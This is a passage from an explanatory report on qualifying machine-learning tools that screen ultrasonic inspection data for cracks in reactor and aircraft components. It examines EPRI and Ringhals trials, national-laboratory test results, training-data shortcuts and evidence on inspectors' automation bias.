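| Mock qualification | 13% to 59% | Flagged every flawed region |

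EPRI attributes the high flag rates in the mock qualification to specimens that contained far more flaws than a real vessel head. This is plausible, but the brief gives neither the number of flaws nor the share of sound regions flagged. Luck is an unlikely explanation for the perfect detection score, since a program that flagged 59% of regions at random would catch all of ten separate flaws only about once in 200 attempts. If the data held 50 separate flaws, a perfect score would support a claim that the detection rate is at least about 94%, at the usual 95% confidence.

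The field trial also gives an idea of what inspectors would have to judge in the second stage. About 56% of the flags came from the boundary of the weld or from mechanical marks, which EPRI thinks an inspector should look at anyway. Only about 13% had no identifiable cause in the tube.

EPRI presented the same two-stage scheme at the International Atomic Energy Agency's General Conference in September 2025. In *Applying AI in the Nuclear Industry*, Czeszumska (2025) concluded that all of EPRI's observations pointed to AI being "qualifiable when paired with human analyst". By then, a plant in Sweden had put a qualified system into use.

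### The Ringhals qualification

The Swedish system inspects reactor vessel head penetrations. These are openings in the thick steel lid of a pressurised water reactor for the metal tubes that let operators control the reaction. Each lid has 60 to 80 openings. Virkkunen (2025), who runs the Finnish company Trueflaw, describes the inspection as extremely difficult, with little data and few flaws available for training. Trueflaw built its model in 2020, and Virkkunen reports that it found all the flaws in a set of qualification data in 2021. Field trials followed in the United States in 2022 and 2023, at plants with a different owner and manufacturer.

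EPRI Journal's *From Hours to Minutes* (2025) gives the fullest account of what happened next. Vattenfall, the utility that runs Ringhals, wanted to use the model as the primary screen, processing all the data before any analyst saw them. Leif Esp, who worked on the project for EPRI, called this "kind of an aggressive first step". Swedish rules required an open qualification and then a blind one. According to this account, Sweden kept the two trials separate, although ENIQ recommends merging them.

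Ringhals had no suitable mock-ups, so EPRI shipped American ones. The Swedish qualification body, SQC, reviewed the technical details, evaluated the mock-ups and approved them. In the blind test, the model had to flag every known flaw before any analyst could start, and it did. The analysts then received the flagged areas and took their part of the test. According to Esp, everyone who took it passed.

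Vattenfall departed from EPRI's 2022 outline in an important way by giving the analysts access to the entire dataset. An analyst who was unsure about a flag could look at the surrounding material or any other data. Their passes are therefore good evidence for the model and analyst working together with all the data available, but weaker evidence for analysts who see only the flags.

Vattenfall used the system in two consecutive outages. At first the analysts didn't trust it and reviewed all the data themselves. Within several days they were confident that it wasn't missing anything, and in the second outage Vattenfall made full use of it from the start.

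That complete recheck is potentially the best evidence from the field, because it covered the areas the model hadn't flagged. How much it proves depends on how many cracks there were. If the vessel heads contained none, the analysts and the model would agree even if the model was poor at detecting cracks. EPRI Journal doesn't report any numbers. A few days of agreement on mostly sound tubes is also a weak reason to stop checking, and it could equally be the start of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's results without checking them, including when it flags nothing.

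Nearly all the public information comes from organisations with an interest in the result. EPRI's *Applying Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning to Reduce Primary Component NDE Inspection* says that EPRI led the model's development and validation. ASNT's *AI Takes on Key Role in Qualified Ultrasonic Testing*, a magazine item on the first use, names Wesdyne as the inspection company and SQC as the issuer of the qualification. But the item closely follows a Trueflaw press release, PR Newswire's *Nuclear Industry First AI Powered Ultrasonic Inspection in Ringhals, Sweden* (2025). It gives the date of first use as 3 June, which is the date of the release, while the release says only "this week".

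SQC doesn't appear to have published its own account. Its general process document, *Qualify NDE System* (2022), is part of the process that Swedish operators use to meet national regulations, but it predates this qualification by three years. EPRI, which helped develop the model and supplied the mock-ups, doesn't explain in its account how SQC kept the key from the developers or whether the model had been tested on the same specimens before. It also doesn't give the number of flaws and analysts in the trial, or the number of false calls the analysts made. A report from SQC could settle these questions, which matter for other plants.

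The qualification was not necessarily lax, since SQC could have refused it and a rule that fails the model for a single miss is strict. But another regulator would need to see SQC's file to rely on the Swedish result.

### American rules in preparation

In the United States, Appendix VIII of the ASME code already has an article on computerised analysis. Orihuela and Swain (2025), in *NDE-related Action Items*, told the NRC that an ASME action would revise the article to cover the use and qualification of machine learning. A companion action would add definitions to the code's glossary, including "assisted" and "autonomous" data analysis. Both actions were in progress in January 2025, with no ballot scheduled.

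Any change will take time to reach the regulations. In February 2026 the NRC proposed adopting the code's 2023 edition (*Approval of the 2023 Edition of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers*, 2026). If ASME put the machine-learning rules into a 2027 edition and the NRC kept to the same pace, the rules would enter federal regulations around 2030. ASME can sometimes move faster by issuing a code case, a separate rule that plants can use before the main text changes. EPRI's two-stage test might not require a new edition or a code case, since EPRI designed it to fit the existing qualification framework.

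Researchers working for the NRC have been more cautious than EPRI about how ready the models are. Elen, Prowant and colleagues (June 2025), from two US national laboratories, said that machine-learning systems were "nearing the capability" to pass performance demonstration tests for ultrasonic inspection of reactor vessel parts. EPRI had announced a perfect score in its mock qualification almost three years earlier. Different standards may partly explain the difference, because an exam that a developer runs on its own model isn't a performance demonstration. The researchers also point out that automated analysis already supports US inspectors in electromagnetic tests of steam generator tubes, and that the industry may soon run short of certified analysts.

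The NRC and the industry met in Rockville on 21 January 2026, and seven of the 17 presentations on the NRC's agenda concerned AI or assisted analysis. Industry representatives presented a qualification protocol, listed in the NRC's *Public Meeting Schedule* (2026) as "AI Qualification Protocol Development". One national laboratory reported on an evaluation of commercially available analysis software, and another on machine learning for ultrasonic data. NRC staff then gave the agency's perspective on using AI in nondestructive examinations.

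The NRC does not appear to have settled on its own qualification rules for these systems. In slides on its wider AI work, it asked companies whether they would prefer agency guidance or an industry-led approach. It acknowledged that without guidance, applicants and evaluators struggle to tell whether an application is complete, and it recommended that companies talk to the agency early and share drafts. According to EPRI Journal, regulators are signalling support for uses that keep analysts involved, but analysis without human review would need substantial further evidence and rule changes. This is EPRI's interpretation, but it is consistent with ASME's plan to define assisted and autonomous analysis separately.

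Until those rules exist, American plants can use the technology for oversight, which EPRI thinks does not need qualification. If the NRC adopted ENIQ's view of the second check, even that use might need a formal test.

### Guidance outside the nuclear industry

Other industries have less detailed guidance. Lloyd's Register's *Guidance Note for the Use of Machine Learning and AI in NDE* is for a wide range of industries, including shipping and offshore energy. It covers data quality, model development and validation, as ENIQ does, but also cybersecurity and whether people can understand the model's output. Cybersecurity would matter to a ship's operator if its scans went to an outside company's servers for analysis. EPRI's field system avoids that risk by processing everything on a separate computer at the plant.

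Lloyd's Register also holds that people remain responsible for the outcome of an inspection. This can be reconciled with ENIQ's description of a model that takes over responsibility for unflagged areas. An inspector can sign for a whole weld after seeing 2% of the data, and the company can hold them responsible for all of it. But the signature doesn't make the other 98% any safer, so the evidence for that part has to come from tests of the model.

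The standards body ASTM International has a guide, E3327, for software that helps inspectors find defects in digital X-ray images. It covers only systems that stay fixed after qualification, so it doesn't apply to software that keeps learning from each day's castings. Tsipursky's *AI Adoption Can Strengthen NDT Engineering Discipline* mentions a standard on AI and machine learning that ASNT has proposed.

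Companies outside the nuclear industry haven't waited for these documents. Virkkunen reports that the inspection company Dekra has used Trueflaw's software on hollow axles since 2019, two years before ENIQ published its recommendations. The scans are noisy, especially those from old axles. The software reports possible flaws, and the inspector looks only at those places. Nobody checks the rest of the axle, so the software is a partial substitute in ENIQ's terms.

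## Test specimens, training data and failures on unfamiliar material

A model that chooses which parts of a weld or an axle an inspector will see has to flag cracks unlike any in its training data. Developers can't collect large numbers of cracks from parts in service because, as Lindgren of the US Air Force Research Laboratory points out, engineers modify or replace a part when they find a growing number of flaws in it. Flawed specimens take time and money to make, and companies already complain about the cost of the 40 to 60 flaws that a POD trial requires, while a neural network may need thousands of examples.

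Sharing specimens spreads the cost. *The Nuclear Materials Check-Up* (2026), from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), describes a library of hundreds of nuclear components that the lab manages for the NRC. Some came from cancelled plants. These have realistic steel and welds but no cracks from service, because the plants never ran, so someone has to add the flaws.

### Where the cracks come from

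Cracks that grew in service are the most realistic, and the Air Force has used parts from old aircraft to get them. But measuring the exact depth of such a crack requires cutting the part open, which destroys the specimen. Earlier inspections also caught many of these cracks, so a collection of them may leave out the kind that inspectors miss.

A specimen maker can instead grow a crack in sound metal by repeatedly heating and cooling one spot. These thermal fatigue cracks resemble real cracks much more closely than a machined slot does, but they may be a poor stand-in for branching corrosion cracks. *The Effect of Different Flaw Data to Machine Learning Powered Ultrasonic Inspection* (Koskinen, Virkkunen and colleagues, 2021) lists the properties of a crack that shape its echo: its position, angle and size, how far open it is, how rough its faces are, and whether anything has filled it. Makers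 also implant ready-made flaws in specimens. The implant can leave its own traces in the scan, and a model may learn to find those instead of the flaw.

Machined notches are cheap to make, and their size is known. However, spark erosion leaves a smooth, open slot, which can be much easier to find than a fatigue crack in a noisy weld. Trainee inspectors can learn from notches because they can reason about how a real crack would differ, but a model can't. Koskinen and colleagues therefore argue that a model's training data must explicitly include those differences.

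Simulation software calculates the echo a flaw would produce. Koskinen and colleagues deliberately kept their simulation simple, and the echo from a simulated 6 mm notch came out slightly longer, denser and more symmetrical than the echo they recorded from a real one. Watson (2026) writes in *CNNP/EPRI Collaboration* that simulations can also be slow and expensive. EPRI plans to have a neural network generate synthetic scans more cheaply, and to explore whether it can extrapolate beyond the recorded data. A synthetic echo from a type of crack that nobody has scanned would still need checking against a real echo from that type.

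To make a virtual flaw, software extracts a real flaw's echo from a scan, changes its strength, and pastes it elsewhere along the weld. Koskinen and colleagues used software from Trueflaw, the company Virkkunen runs, to turn six flaws in one mock-up into about 7,000 images, roughly half of them with flaws. They weakened the echoes to imitate smaller flaws, though a real small crack may differ from a large one in more than echo strength. They also copied and replaced patches of flaw-free weld so that the model couldn't succeed by detecting the editing.

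Even so, because every image showed the same weld, the model learned that weld's pattern as a shortcut that would have been useless in any other pipe. The team cut the images in half so that the background varied more. They compare such shortcuts to an image classifier's use of the snow behind wolves to tell them from huskies.

Testing on held-back images would not expose this kind of shortcut, because they would show the same weld. The test set needs specimens and original flaws that were not used in training, and the qualification set needs specimens and flaws used in neither. Ideally, someone else makes the qualification flaws by a different method, because a model that had learned to recognise one maker's implants could pass on every specimen from that maker and fail in the plant.

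### A commercial system on PNNL's mock-ups

The best independent evidence on a commercial system comes from an NRC-sponsored test. In *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis*, Elen, Prowant and colleagues (2025) tried Trueflaw's "Box" on dissimilar metal welds, which join parts made of different metals, such as a carbon steel nozzle and a stainless steel pipe. The model they tested is different from the one Ringhals uses on vessel heads.

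Most of the mock-ups were pipe-to-nozzle welds 12 to 14 inches (about 30 to 36 cm) across, and one was 36 inches. Two had an extra layer of weld metal over the joint. The flaws were mainly thermal fatigue cracks running around the pipe, with a few machined notches. Although the specimens came from PNNL, it scanned the welds from both sides using the same procedure that had produced Box's training data, which should have helped the model.

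A Level III inspector then compared each mark in Box's output with the known flaws and graded it as a detection, a false call or a reject. Rejects were marks of zero size and repeat marks on a flaw Box had already found. In one example, Box made six marks on a weld with two flaws, of which two were detections, three were repeats and one had zero size. The position data were too limited for PNNL to match marks to flaws by overlap, so the grades depend partly on the inspector's judgement.

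The version that PNNL received in April 2025 detected 92.5% of the flaws and missed three, which implies 40 flaws, or fewer if PNNL counted some twice, once from each side. The slides give 95% bounds of 81% and 99%. Precision was 0.44, so the 37 detections came with about 48 false calls. Precision leaves out repeat marks, which an inspector at a plant would also have had to look at.

The slides also report a "false call probability" of 44%. This equals the precision, the share of marks that were correct, and may be the same ratio under another name. About 56% of the marks were false. The 44% cannot be a false-call rate per unflawed region, because PNNL did not count unflawed regions. PNNL considers such a count inapplicable to software that only marks suspected flaws. The 48 false calls would be a rate of 4.8% if the welds had contained 1,000 unflawed regions, and 24% if they had contained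 200.

A newer version arrived in mid-2025. Elen reports in *Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections* that it found every flaw but made more false calls. The slides describe this as an improvement, and it may be one for a tool that screens data, since missing a crack is worse than checking a sound area unnecessarily. But Trueflaw could have raised both detections and false calls just by lowering the threshold for marking a possible flaw. Elen does not give the new number of false calls, which would help show whether that happened. Under EPRI's two-stage exam, the April version would have failed outright if any of its three misses lay within the procedure's scope, while the later one would have gone on to the human stage with all its false calls.

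In June 2026, PNNL said it was still evaluating an AI screening tool but gave no detection figures. Its next steps include trying Box on virtually modified flaws. The NRC (2026) agenda lists a PNNL talk on virtual flaw technology in January.

### A network that found nothing and scored 73%

Oak Ridge National Laboratory, PNNL's partner in the project, counted images of sound metal when calculating accuracy in its own experiments. Its researchers trained a small neural network on scans of four saw cuts in one stainless steel plate, then tested it on a section of pipe with three thermal fatigue cracks. The network labelled all 480 images sound, which was correct for 352 of them, so its accuracy was 73% even though it found no cracks. Box had found 37 of 40 flaws with an accuracy of 0.42, because PNNL's calculation did not count the sound metal that Box correctly left unmarked.

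On another pipe, a network trained on the same plate flagged 262 of 270 flaw images (97%) and none of the 327 sound ones. That pipe contained fatigue cracks as well as saw cuts, so training on saw cuts can prepare a network for fatigue cracks. The position of the cracks is a likelier reason for the failure. *An Assessment of Machine Learning Applied to Ultrasonic Nondestructive Evaluation* (Sun, Ramuhalli and Meyer, 2023) notes that the cracks in the pipe section lay on the far side of the weld from the probe, so the sound had to cross the weld, which weakens the signal and adds noise.

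Their report for the NRC covers tests of many more combinations. Each image is a cross-section of the echoes at one position along the weld. The probe sent 45-degree shear waves unless the table lists something else.

| Training data | Test data | Flaw images found | Sound images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate 1, saw cuts | Plate 2, similar saw cuts | 83% | 5% |
| Plate 1, saw cuts | Whole pipe, saw cuts and fatigue cracks | 89% | 14% |
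| Plate 1, saw cuts | Pipe section, fatigue cracks beyond the weld | 31% | 8% |
| Plates 1 and 2, saw cuts | The same pipe section | 95% | 50% |
| Plate 1, saw cuts | Plate 1 again, with a longitudinal-wave probe | 35% | 0% |
| Plate 1, saw cuts | Plate 1 again, at 60 or 70 degrees | 0% | 0% |
| Plate 1, saw cuts | Two dissimilar metal welds | 7% and 2% | 2% and 0% |
| Whole pipe, fatigue cracks only | Saw cuts in the same pipe | 92% | 11% |
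| Whole pipe, fatigue cracks only | The other three stainless specimens | 0% to 20% | 0% |

The network found no flaws in the pipe section using data from a phased-array probe, which steers its beam electronically. The 31% detection rate shown here came from a simpler probe. Each specimen holds only a few flaws, and Sun and colleagues warn that any one of these results might provide limited information. The results are more convincing taken together. Changing the beam angle was enough to make the network miss every flaw in the plate it had trained on.

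More data of the same sort did not solve the problem. When the team added the second plate, detection in the pipe section rose from 31% to 95%, but false calls rose from 8% to 50% and accuracy fell from 76% to 62%. The extra saw cuts closely resembled the first four, so they doubled the amount of data without adding much variety.

The last two rows of the table show why one specimen shouldn't supply both training and test data. A developer who trained on the fatigue cracks in the whole pipe and tested on its saw cuts would report 92% detection. The same network detected at most 20% of the flaws in other specimens.

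Small differences in how the software prepared the images had equally large effects. The researchers normally cropped away surface noise and corrected for the equipment's gain (its amplification setting). Without the cropping, detection on the second plate fell from 83% to zero. Without the gain correction, it fell to 28% on that plate but rose slightly on the whole pipe. A frozen model therefore has to include these steps, or the system in use will differ from the one that passed. A slight shift in a scan's starting point also put some images at the edges of flaws in the wrong class, and such labelling errors could cut accuracy by 20% or more.

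Developers often try to add variety by augmentation, making altered copies of real scans. The Oak Ridge team shifted images sideways, changed the gain and added noise. This apparently raised an anomaly-detection model's area under the ROC curve from a range of about 0.6 to 0.98, depending on the test, to a range of 0.97 to 0.999. The slide showing the two sets of curves doesn't clearly match each range to its curves, but its heading, on the importance of rich training data, supports that reading. Augmentation can prepare a model for a weaker echo or a noisier weld, but shifting a 45-degree scan sideways won't produce what a 70-degree beam would have recorded.

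Miorelli, Bannouf and colleagues, including Sun and Ramuhalli, are more optimistic in *Assessment of classification results of welding defects on UT testing signals* (2025). They trained each model on about 500 labelled samples from one weld specimen, tested it on three others, and report good generalisation, though their abstract gives no detection rates. They aimed for models that work across specimens under a given inspection procedure. This is easier than handling a new probe or angle, and closer to how a qualified system would operate.

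### Rare signals and average errors

Lindgren is more worried about single large errors than about averages. In an experiment with synthetic data, researchers used training sets of 50 to 14,000 examples and varied the noise from zero to a tenth of the signal's strength. More data and less noise both reduced the typical error, but small training sets led to occasional large errors even without noise, so clean signals didn't make up for the lack of data. The data were not inspection scans, so the experiment can't show how often a real system would miss a large crack.

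Lindgren argues that even with a large training set, statistical methods tend to dismiss unusual features unless the data contain many examples of them. A model that misclassifies only a rare form of crack loses almost no accuracy, so training does little to correct the error, even though that crack could bring down an aircraft. If developers make the model more sensitive to anything unusual, Lindgren expects so many false calls that the tool would no longer be worth using.

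Oak Ridge's results illustrate that trade-off. On the pipe where the ordinary network found 97% of flaw images with no false calls, an anomaly detector missed only one of 269 flaw images but flagged 183 of 327 sound ones (56%).

Developers also cannot easily list every condition that training data should cover. In eddy-current testing, a coil induces currents in the metal, and cracks of the same size can give signals that differ by more than 20% of the screen's height. Even a simple joint, with a fastener through two sheets of metal, has up to 22 factors that might affect the signal, including tilted holes, shims and assembly stress. Testing every combination of just two values per factor would take about 4.2 million trials.

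### Broader data, alarms and human review

Supporters of machine learning can argue that these problems call for better training and supervision of models, and some evidence supports them. An Oak Ridge network trained only on the fatigue cracks in the pipe section wrongly flagged 67% of the flaw-free images from one plate and 99% from the other. After the team retrained it on four saw cuts from the whole pipe, false calls fell to 9% and 22%, while the network still found 89% and 83% of the flaw images. The new saw cuts looked much like those in the plates, so they supplied variety that the earlier training data lacked.

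A system can also warn its users when the data look unfamiliar. An ordinary classifier gives an answer for any image, even one from a probe it was never trained on. Sun, Ramuhalli and Meyer, in *Anomaly Detection of Weld Flaws Using Ultrasonic B-scan Images and Autoencoder*, evaluate an autoencoder trained only on images of sound metal. An autoencoder compresses each image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from it. This one should rebuild images of sound welds well and other images badly, so a large difference between the original and the rebuilt image triggers a flag.

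Such an alarm would probably detect a different probe, because the whole image changes. It is less likely to detect a crack hidden behind a weld, because the crack's faint echo may look almost like that of defect-free metal. The software could also reject any file whose recorded probe, angle or gain falls outside the qualified range. This simpler safeguard would catch many of the failures in the table.

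Lindgren's laboratory combines machine learning with other methods and leaves the final decision to a person, an approach it calls assisted data analysis. Some of the algorithms follow rules that copy an inspector's steps, while others compare the signal with a physical model of the part. John Aldrin, who predicted that a chatbot could one day pass the Level III exam, worked on all three of Lindgren's main examples.

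One algorithm screens composite wing and fuselage skins during manufacture. Inspectors must scan the whole surface with ultrasound and typically reject any separation between layers more than 6.35 mm across, or porosity above 2%. The algorithm goes through the scan much as an inspector would and highlights suspected defects, and a trained inspector makes the decision. Lindgren reports that this has greatly sped up inspection, but the figures are not public. Another, for rotating engine parts, compares eddy-current signals with simulations to separate real indications from the effects of a tilted probe. In 2023 it had not yet been formally validated.

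The C-130 transport aircraft provides the strongest case. Cracks can form in a spar cap, a structural beam in the wing, where other features also reflect sound. The developers refined the algorithm on more than 2,000 inspection opportunities from mock-ups and parts taken from aircraft, ran a full POD study, and put the system into service in 2004. Field teams checked data quality before the algorithm processed the data, and an engineer reviewed every suspected crack.

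This shows that the Air Force could validate automated analysis on a difficult part more than twenty years before the Ringhals qualification. It is weaker evidence that neural networks can be validated, because the C-130 system relied heavily on physics and hand-written rules. The engineer also reviewed only what the algorithm had flagged, so they could reject a false call but not find a crack the algorithm had missed.

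### Chatbots that look at inspection images

Many current chatbots accept images, so an inspector could give one a scan and ask whether it shows a crack. Published tests of chatbots on inspection images are scarce. *Do Multimodal Large Language Models Understand Welding?* (2025) tested GPT-4o and LLaVA-1.6, an openly available model, on judging images of welds. Both models are now old, and judging how a weld looks is different from finding a crack inside it.

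*An Integrated Vision-and-Language Pretraining (VLP) and Visual Question Answering (VQA) model* (2026) describes a model that answers questions about NDE images from a test facility at Rutgers University, which is closer to the inspector's task. Researchers often score such answers by how closely the wording matches a reference answer. This would be a poor way to score an inspection, because "a crack at the weld root" and "no crack at the weld root" have opposite meanings but differ by only one word.

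No one appears to have published a blind trial of an image-reading chatbot on ultrasonic scans of specimens with known flaws. Such a trial would need to count misses and false calls, as PNNL did, and show the chatbot the same scan at several gains and colour scales. A screenshot that an inspector sends to a chatbot has whatever settings were on the screen, and a wrong gain alone cut the Oak Ridge network's detection rate from 83% to 28%.

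## How inspectors perform when AI points them to the data

An inspection can record a crack clearly and still fail because nobody notices it. *Human Factors in Nondestructive Examination* (Sanquist, Morrow and colleagues, 2022) describes two such failures in ultrasonic inspections of reactor vessel heads. At the Shearon Harris plant, analysts missed an indication in 2012 that a review of the same data found a year later. At Palisades, a visual inspection in 2018 found a leak from a crack that analysts had missed in eight ultrasonic inspections over 11 years.

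Both plants had used qualified procedures, and both cracks showed in the recorded data. The Shearon Harris analysts had worked long hours in cramped, noisy quarters with many distractions. The Palisades analysts had trained mainly on cracks that start on the outside of the tube, so they dismissed one on the inside as harmless geometry. They also compared each scan only with the most recent one, which hid the crack's slow growth. Neither plant had a second analyst review the data independently.

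Sanquist and Harrison (2021) report in *Human Factors of Encoded Ultrasonic Examinations in Nuclear Power Plants* that long shifts and round-the-clock work are common in this kind of inspection. They found no earlier research on how people analyse the ultrasonic data, so they turned to radiology. Studies there have found errors in about 3.5% to 4% of imaging examinations, and in roughly 42% of those errors the reader had not seen the abnormality.

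Software that points analysts to suspicious echoes might prevent mistakes like these, but inspections also fail in other ways. At the Ginna plant, staff had recorded the wrong material for a weld, so the inspectors used the wrong procedure. At North Anna, inspectors missed five large cracks. Later modelling showed that their probes sent sound into the metal at 30 degrees instead of the specified 40, and software can't flag echoes that a probe doesn't pick up.

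### Days of reading cut to hours

EPRI, which led development of the screening model for vessel heads, presents it as a remedy for fatigue and distraction. In EPRI's 2022 field trial, the team analyzed the previous outage's data in four hours. The analyst estimated from experience that this would have taken nearly three days without the model. The model flagged 2% of the new outage's data, and the review averaged about four minutes per tube, or just over five hours for all 78, including the time spent noting the reason for every flag.

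Later reports give shorter review times. Czeszumska reports two minutes per tube and under three hours for a whole head with the model, apparently compared with 90 minutes of concentrated work per tube without it. EPRI (2025) reports that review time fell from four days to about four hours in one field trial, and from several days to under three hours at one utility.

All these figures measure time. EPRI expects rested analysts to miss fewer flaws, which is plausible, but the 2022 trial couldn't show it. The team using the model reached the same results as the inspection company's full review, so neither caught a flaw the other had missed. Also, nobody was waiting for the EPRI team's answer before restarting the reactor.

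### A filter or a second reader

Suppose a model flags 95% of flaws and an inspector recognises 95% of the flaws in the data they read. If the inspector sees only the regions the model flags, the two together find 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of the flaws. If both read all the data independently and either may report a flaw, they miss only the flaws that both miss, so they find 1 − 0.05², or 99.75%. Out of 1,000 flaws, an inspector who sees only flagged regions would miss about 98, an inspector working alone would miss 50, and two independent readers would miss two or three.

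Screening can therefore make a good inspector miss more flaws. It helps only if the inspector recognises a substantially larger share of flaws in the flagged data than in the full data. Cumblidge and D'Agostino estimated that nuclear inspectors detect 75% to 85% of flaws in laboratory conditions. With a model that flags 95% of flaws, an inspector who finds 80% in the full data would need to recognise more than about 84% of the flagged flaws to do better than working alone. At 95% recognition, the inspector and model together would miss about half as many flaws as the inspector did alone. The safety case for screening depends on how much better inspectors read when they have less to read, and EPRI hasn't published a measurement of that.

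Real teams fall between the two extremes. Let *m* be the share of flaws that the model misses, *q* the chance that the inspector also misses a flaw the model has missed, and *r* the chance that the inspector dismisses a flaw the model has flagged. The team's detection rate is then:

*D* = 1 − *mq* − (1 − *m*)*r*

For a model that misses 5% of flaws, this gives:

| Arrangement | *q* | *r* | Team finds |
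|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector sees only the flags | 100% | 5% | 90.25% |
| Both read everything independently, and every flag counts as a report | 5% | 0% | 99.75% |
| The same, but the model's misses are hard for the inspector too | 50% | 0% | 97.5% |
| The same, but the inspector may also overrule flags | 50% | 5% | 92.75% |

Defects that both the model and the inspector tend to miss, such as cracks on the far side of a weld, raise *q*. Deference raises *q* further, because an inspector who trusts the model looks less carefully where it has flagged nothing. If *q* reaches 100%, the inspector adds no detections, even with access to every scan.

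Human readers aren't independent of one another either. Their practice of relying on the last report explains the eight misses at Palisades far better than bad luck does. A model that has never seen that report could be a useful second reader. It might also miss different flaws than a person would, as EPRI's model apparently did at the unnamed American plant where examiners had repeatedly missed or misjudged cracks.

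Counting every report from either reader also adds false calls. If each reader independently makes false calls on 3% of sound regions, the team makes them on 5.9%. Someone then has to reject the false calls, and will sometimes reject a report of a real crack.

### When the model is wrong

Psychologists divide the errors that automation bias causes into two kinds. In an error of omission, the inspector misses a crack because the model didn't flag it. In an error of commission, the inspector follows wrong advice, for example by reporting a harmless weld echo as a crack because the model drew a box around it. People can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that audit software, notes that this often results from false alarms.

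The best experiment on inspection data comes from Bertović (2016), in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*. Seventy trainee inspectors at two training centres checked a report that they thought an automated aid had produced. The report covered seven eddy-current images of welds with 36 real flaws. Bertović had written it and planted seven errors: three missed flaws, two wrong sizes and two false alarms. Half the trainees read that the aid was almost always correct, and the other half read that it was not always correct. Software recorded what many of them did on screen.

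On average, the trainees accepted 1.75 of the three misses, about one of the two wrong sizes and about one of the two false alarms. Every trainee accepted at least one error. The instructions required them to zoom in on every indication and measure it, but only 57% zoomed in on all of them and only 39% measured them all. Those who accepted two or three of the misses had checked less than the others. Telling trainees that the aid was fallible made no difference to how they rated it, and Bertović found no reason to expect that it affected their work.

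The aid missed three of 36 flaws, so *m* in the formula above is about 8%. The trainees missed 58% of the flaws the aid had missed (*q*) and dismissed about 1% of those it had found (*r*). The formula then gives a team detection rate of 94%, which matches what Bertović measured. The aid alone had found about 92%, so the trainees improved on it slightly but were far from acting as an independent second reader.

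The trainees also lowered the share of correctly sized indications from the aid's 94% to 86%. About 71% of them changed at least one correct size. Bertović suspects that many had misunderstood the sizing rule or mishandled the spreadsheet, so these changes may be weak evidence that they distrusted the aid.

The experiment had no control group, so it can't show how much of the 58% was due to automation bias. Some trainees might have missed the same flaws without the aid. The trainees were also new to data analysis, and the aid was wrong on about 18% of the task, much more often than anyone would accept from a qualified model. Rarer errors might be easier to overlook. Trainees who caught the aid's first error early went on to accept 2.9 of the seven errors on average, compared with 4.1 for those who caught one later.

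Another of Bertović's experiments fits that pattern. Fifty-five participants checked a report, supposedly written by a previous inspector, that was about one-third wrong. Bertović expected participants who were told the inspector was very experienced to check less carefully, but they didn't. As a group, the participants found more flaws than the report listed and removed many of its false alarms. They had probably noticed how poor the report was. An inspector using a good model may go years without a similar sign that its output needs checking.

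No one appears to have published a more recent experiment on how qualified inspectors rely on AI. Tunukovic, McKnight and colleagues (2025), in *Human machine collaborative automation strategies for ultrasonic phased array data analysis*, tested three models on two carbon-fibre parts with 36 manufactured defects. Together the models found all the defects, in 94 seconds for one part and 57 for the other, but these results don't measure the performance of the people who would supervise them. *Human-in-the-Loop*, from the German materials institute BAM, is a conceptual paper on how inspectors make decisions with AI.

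### Wrong advice in medicine

In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, Adam Stein (2026) of the Breakthrough Institute, an American think tank, raises concerns about nuclear regulators who use AI to summarise documents and check them against requirements. Stein argues that the problem also arises in slow desk work, though in a different form. Reviewers have time to think, but over months they may learn that the AI is usually right and that checking it is tedious. The same would apply to a Level III who uses a chatbot to look up acceptance limits. Stein acknowledges that there is little direct evidence from nuclear review, and relies mainly on evidence from medicine and aviation.

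The most useful of Stein's examples is a randomised study of clinicians in 13 US states, who diagnosed patients from written cases. Accurate AI advice raised their diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. On those figures, an AI would have to be right in roughly 72% to 80% of cases to leave average accuracy unchanged. When the biased AI also explained its reasoning, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the starting level, and the improvement over biased advice without an explanation could have been due to chance.

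Radiologists' work is closer to an inspector's, because they also search images that are mostly normal. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) recounts an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestions were deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell further among inexperienced radiologists, from 79.7% to 19.8%.

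That experiment mostly concerns errors of commission. For errors of omission, Bertović describes an older study by Alberdi and colleagues in which experienced readers looked at 60 mammograms, half of them with cancer. The software had marked ten of the cancers correctly, marked the wrong place on 11 and left nine unmarked. Readers who used the software found significantly fewer of the cancers it had mismarked or left unmarked than readers who worked without it. Reactor analysts could miss cracks in the same way, even if they have access to all the data.

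People defer to other people as well as to machines. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* cites another study in which wrong advice lowered doctors' accuracy whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or from a person. The Palisades analysts relied too much on their predecessors' reports, with no AI involved.

Other research is more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that found none tested experts on tasks from their own work, and the few such studies that did find bias found much weaker effects. Many of the other studies used paid online workers, who knew little about what they were judging and had no reason to be careful. Trained inspectors may therefore do better than the average experiment suggests,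 though the mammogram results are a reason for doubt.

The strongest evidence for AI-assisted reading is MASAI, a Swedish trial led by Kristina Lång of Lund University. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each examination for risk, then one radiologist read the lower-risk examinations and two read the highest-risk ones. Radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and did 44% fewer readings.

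The trial's 2026 results cover cancers diagnosed between screenings, which are the nearest equivalent to missed flaws. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its goal of showing that AI support was no worse.

MASAI shows that automation bias doesn't have to cancel out the benefits of AI. But a radiologist still looked at every mammogram, including those the software marked as safe. The trial therefore supports replacing a second reader with software much more than it supports hiding 98% of the data from the only reader. Inspection also has no good equivalent of the trial's follow-up, because a missed crack may not leak for a decade.

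### Keeping inspectors alert

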